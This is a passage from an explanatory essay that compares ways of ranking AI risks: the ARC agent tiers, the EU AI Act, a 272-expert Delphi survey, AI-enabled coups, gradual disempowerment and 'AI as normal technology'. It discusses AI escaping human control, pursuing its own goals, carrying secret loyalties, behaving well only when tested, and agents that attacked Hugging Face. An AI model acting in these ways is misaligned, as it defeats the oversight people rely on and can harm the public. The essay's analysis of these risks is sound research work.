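Even if the claim were true, having more kinds of risk would not necessarily make a system more dangerous. A simple program that launches missiles might have only a few of the listed risks and still be more dangerous than a self-copying photo sorter that has all of them to a tiny degree. The paper defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, and doesn't claim that all the risks it lists matter equally. The superset claim is better read as a warning to safety engineers that they should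 check for more risks as autonomy increases. The paper also recommends that developers discourage or prohibit their customers from building highly autonomous systems, because adequate ways of managing the risks are lacking.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* comes closest to a numerical ranking. It scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including its autonomy, the scale of harm it could do and whether anyone could undo its actions. A single 3 puts the agent in Tier 3, the highest, so that low scores elsewhere don't hide one serious danger. An agent also goes in Tier 3 if it has the top level of autonomy, at which the user can only observe.

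The framework includes illustrative scores for seven types of agent. They describe typical cases and are not measurements of real products.

| Type of agent | Total out of 36 | Dimensions scoring 3 | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 28 | Autonomy, continuous feedback loops, long-term memory, sensitive data | 3 |
| Tool-using | 25 | Reach into other systems, routes by which data can leave | 3 |
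| Physical | 23 | Autonomy, authority to act, scale of harm, irreversibility | 3 |
| Decision support | 17 | Sensitive data | 3 |
| Transaction | 15 | None | 2 |
| Knowledge assistant | 14 | None | 2 |
| Coding assistant that only suggests code | 14 | None | 2 |

Physical agents, such as driverless cars and surgical robots, are in Tier 3 but score five points lower in total than autonomous software agents. However, they score 3 for both scale of harm and irreversibility, while software agents score 2 for each. Software agents have the higher total because they score at least 2 on every dimension, including those about data and memory, where physical agents score low. A company that cared only about the worst possible accident would rank physical agents first.

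Tier 3 also includes decision support systems, such as a program that advises doctors, even though a person makes every final decision. These systems qualify because they handle sensitive data, so an agent in the top tier isn't necessarily hard to control.

The illustrative transaction agent's score for authority looks wrong. It gets a 1, the score for agents that only read or advise, but the framework describes transaction agents as able to make payments and purchases, and its scoring guide gives a 3 to any agent with full authority to execute transactions. A 3 would move the transaction agent into the top tier. This wouldn't change the place of autonomous agents, but it shows how much such rankings depend on the scorer's judgement.

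The framework's safeguards for Tier 3, its top tier, include outside validation, continuous monitoring and possibly approval by the company's board. All of these depend on a company still controlling its agent. A system with no human controller would be in Tier 3 because of its autonomy, but nobody could apply the safeguards to it.

### The EU AI Act ranks mainly by use

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI into four broad classes, mostly according to what people use it for. It bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. It treats other uses as high-risk, including ranking job applicants and deciding who gets credit, and requires developers to design those systems so that people can oversee them. For a third class, it mainly requires openness, so a company may have to tell customers that they are talking to a chatbot. Most other AI, such as spam filters, faces few or no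 new obligations.

The Act's definition of an AI system mentions "varying levels of autonomy", but more autonomy does not by itself move a system into a higher risk class. A program that ranks job applications can therefore be high-risk even if a member of staff checks every result. The horoscope seller might have to disclose that it is a machine but avoid the Act's stricter duties, even though nobody can stop it. A ranking based on lack of a controller would place the horoscope seller above the job-application program.

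Ranking by use makes sense for a law, because regulators can usually find out what a company uses a program for and punish the company if it disobeys. It works less well for an agent that chooses its own tasks. The same agent might order stationery in the morning and screen job applicants in the afternoon, without anyone deciding that it should start high-risk work. ARC's developers make the related criticism that the Act does not properly consider agents, because lawmakers finished it before agents were common.

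The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which depend less on use. *Risk Sources* explains that the Act presumes a model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk to society as a whole, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. That threshold is a hundredth of the one at which Aguirre would ban a system with all three properties. One of the Act's recitals includes models that copy themselves and problems of control among the systemic risks to consider, but the Act has no class for systems that nobody controls.

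### What 272 experts ranked

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) ranks causes of harm using the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The study included 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

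The experts considered 24 risks over the five years to 2030. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or something comparable, such as a global collapse of democracy. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no new safeguards against AI risks, and once assuming they would add "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones.

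MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a plain-language guide to the study, defines the risk closest to a system with no human controller as AI "pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". The table compares this risk with the five that had the highest mean severity.

| Risk | Mean severity out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new safeguards | Chance with pragmatic safeguards |
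|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | No higher than 3.44 | About 17% | 9% |

The 17 per cent is approximate because it is the sum of the remaining 9 per cent and the eight-point fall reported in the study.

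AI pursuing its own goals ranks sixth or lower by mean severity, but this rank is a poor measure of how dangerous the experts think it is. Only 0.05 points on a five-point scale separate the top five risks. The experts also rated AI pursuing its own goals as more likely to cause a catastrophe than false information, which ranks fifth, and about as likely as competitive dynamics, which ranks near the top.

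The two measures can disagree because averaging gives each step on the severity scale equal weight, although a step near the top represents far more harm. Suppose one risk is certain to cause a "severe" loss of $10 billion, which is level 4. Another has an even chance of causing a negligible loss, at level 1, or a catastrophic loss of $100 billion, at level 5. The first has the higher mean severity, 4 compared with 3, but the second has an expected loss of about $50 billion, five times that of the first.

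The differences in the chance of catastrophe are also too small to support a firm ranking. The 95 per cent interval is 16.9 to 26.4 per cent for dangerous capabilities, 15.1 to 27.5 for weapons and cyberattacks, and 12.1 to 24.8 for power centralisation. These intervals reflect uncertainty about the experts' average opinion, so the uncertainty about what will happen is greater.

The experts also rated only the risks they knew about. Of the 272 experts, 125 claimed expertise in AI pursuing its own goals, 84 in weapons and cyberattacks, and 71 in false information. If specialists tend to worry most about their own subject, the ranking partly reflects how worried each group is. When all the experts chose their top three concerns from the full list, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 per cent, followed by power centralisation with 23.5 per cent. AI pursuing its own goals was not among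 the five most common choices.

The estimates are higher than some others, partly because the study sets the threshold for catastrophe at one million deaths. According to Saeri and colleagues, forecasting tournaments that set it at around 800 million produced estimates of between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030. Subject experts also tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. The survey sample was not random, since some of the experts nominated themselves.

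The argument for ranking free-standing systems highest depends mostly on extinction and permanent loss of control, and this survey was not designed to compare risks on either. Its definition of catastrophe, level 5, covers both a loss of $101 billion and the extinction of humanity, so the scale cannot show that one risk is much more likely than another to end in extinction. The five-year limit also leaves out systems that might only become powerful enough after 2030.

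### Why the survey's categories do not fit

Even a perfect survey with these 24 categories could not give a probability of catastrophe for free-standing systems, because such systems overlap with several categories and match none. A supervised chatbot that flatters its users against its maker's wishes is pursuing the wrong goal, but it is not free-standing, because people can retrain it. The charity's book-preserving system has no controller but still does what its founders asked. It belongs in the wrong-goal category only when its goal conflicts with what people want, as when it defies the court order.

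The category of dangerous capabilities overlaps even more. It covers systems that are good at deception, hacking, designing weapons or spreading copies of themselves, and the harm can come from malicious people, misaligned AI or accidents. Both an escaped system that designed a virus and a fully controlled system that designed the same virus for a terrorist could count here. The 21.5 per cent figure includes both cases without separating them.

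Weapons and cyberattacks are easier to place, because Saeri and colleagues explain that this category requires a person to use AI as a weapon. An attack that a free-standing system started by itself would belong in another category. But a person could deliberately use AI to create a free-standing weapon, and the same event would then fit two or three categories.

Some of the categories cause others. In competitive dynamics, developers or countries race one another and release unsafe systems as a result, and one of those systems might be free-standing. Ranking competition above AI with its own goals is a little like ranking drunk driving above car crashes. The ranking may be useful for deciding what to prevent, but it doesn't show that competition is worse than the AI it could produce.

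Adding the percentages would therefore count some catastrophes more than once, and using only the figure for AI pursuing its own goals would leave others out. The experts also disagreed sharply about how likely misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation were to cause a catastrophe, because there are no past cases from which to estimate a rate. But the large group of specialists in the study did not consider the harm from misaligned AI clearly worse than the harm people might do with AI they control.

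### People who stay in control

Some researchers think the greater danger comes from AI that obeys people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a very small group seize control of a country. Coups have always needed help from many people, any of whom might warn the authorities or refuse to fire on a crowd. AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove this protection.

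A made-up example shows how much the number of helpers might matter. Suppose each helper has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting the plot. The chance that nobody reports it is about 90 per cent with ten helpers and about 0.004 per cent (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) with 1,000.

Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. The head of a state or company could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Someone inside a developer could secretly build such a loyalty into a model before the army or government adopts it. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan a takeover and break into opponents' computers.

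In this threat, an ambitious person supplies the goal, so the AI doesn't need to have bad goals of its own or to escape. That person may already have money, legal authority and access to weapons, which a free-standing system would have to acquire. Such people certainly exist, but nobody has yet documented a free-standing AI system. If likelihood counts for much in a ranking, this is a strong reason to put controlled AI first.

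A person who used AI to seize power would still have human needs and would usually want a living population and a working economy, so extinction is less likely than it would be with an AI system whose goals were incompatible with human survival. A dictator can also die, lose a war or change their mind, though AI might help a regime last much longer than past ones. An AI system capable of running an army for a dictator might also be capable of disobeying the dictator, so humans could lose control of AI after a dictator had used it to take power.

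The two dangers also partly call for opposite remedies. A system is less likely to become free-standing if one person can reliably direct every copy of it, but someone planning a coup would want that same control. Davidson and his co-authors recommend checking models for secret loyalties and sharing access to powerful capabilities among several parties. Shared control could reduce both dangers if any of several people can stop a system but no one person can direct it alone. Aguirre would prevent both by not building the system. He expects smarter-than-human AI to concentrate power in companies or governments if they control it, and in the AI itself if they do not.

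### Control that nobody notices losing

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future without any system going rogue. As Saeri and colleagues summarise the argument, economies, states and cultures now depend on human labour, thought and consent, so people can influence them by striking, voting or spending their money elsewhere. If AI does more of the work, these actions may have less effect.

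Each step could look sensible, as when a company replaces its accountants with AI because its rivals have done so. A government that collects most of its taxes from AI companies has less reason to worry about unhappy workers. People spend more time with culture produced by AI, which shapes what they want from politics. The changes reinforce one another, because companies that have replaced their workers can lobby a government that no longer relies on those workers' taxes.

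On this account, every AI system might have an attentive owner who could switch it off. But any one company's owner would go bankrupt by doing so, and no one could switch off the whole economy. The hospital that cannot safely turn off its admissions system has a similar problem on a far smaller scale. A ranking that covers only individual systems without controllers would miss this problem, because none of the systems involved would be free-standing.

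In the survey, the experts put the chance of catastrophe with pragmatic safeguards at 11 per cent for inequality and unemployment, 11 per cent for power centralisation and 9 per cent for AI pursuing its own goals. The differences are small, but they give some support to the view that engineers can do more about a misbehaving system than about an economy where workers are no longer needed.

A gradual process leaves people time to respond. They might notice their influence shrinking and tax AI companies, share out ownership, or reserve certain decisions for humans while their votes still counted. They could also use AI that works faithfully for them to understand what was happening and to organise. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that people would be losing the very ability to respond. That is a serious objection, but people would have to miss many chances to act over many years, whereas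 a hostile and very capable free-standing system might allow only one chance. Gradual disempowerment could still be more likely, and its result might be just as permanent.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether either kind of takeover should rank so high. They expect AI to be as important as electricity or the internet, but to spread slowly, as those did. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners had to reorganise the buildings and the work. Hospitals, banks and governments will also need time to adapt to AI, and safety rules will slow them further wherever mistakes could do serious harm.

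Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between a system's capability and its power, meaning what people allow it to affect. For example, a highly capable program with no access to a bank account cannot spend money. They expect companies to demand a record of reliable performance on minor tasks before trusting AI with important ones, because an uncontrollable agent would be bad for business. People could also limit what systems can do using familiar methods that don't require people to be more intelligent than the AI, such as audits, monitoring, restricted permissions and devices that cut a system off when it behaves strangely.

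On this view, accidents and misuse matter more than a rogue superintelligence, and society should prepare for them by becoming more resilient. Better computer security, for example, would help against both human criminals and escaped AI, so it would be useful even if one of those threats turned out to be imaginary. That is an advantage over measures that make sense only if a particular forecast is right.

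The history of AI agents so far fits this account fairly well. OpenAI could still stop even the agents that attacked Hugging Face once it knew what they were doing. But monitoring is one of the familiar methods, and OpenAI, a leading developer, did not monitor those agents well enough.

Slow adoption is also less reassuring about free-standing systems than about job losses. Millions of employers have to change how they work before AI can transform an economy, but a single careless or malicious developer might release a free-standing system. Companies also don't bear all the harm their mistakes cause. Saeri and colleagues point out that a developer that slows down to improve safety bears the loss alone, while everyone shares the benefit.

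A record of good behaviour is weaker evidence if a system can recognise when people are testing it, as some recent models show signs of doing. An employer has the same problem with a cashier who steals only when the cameras are off, and the usual answer is to check the till as well. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people can limit the damage without knowing a system's goals. This works only if the system cannot get around the limits, so their case is strongest for AI of roughly today's ability and weakest for the vastly more capable systems that most worry Bengio and Aguirre. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that planning for such systems is useful, and much of their disagreement with those who rank free-standing AI first is about whether to expect such systems.
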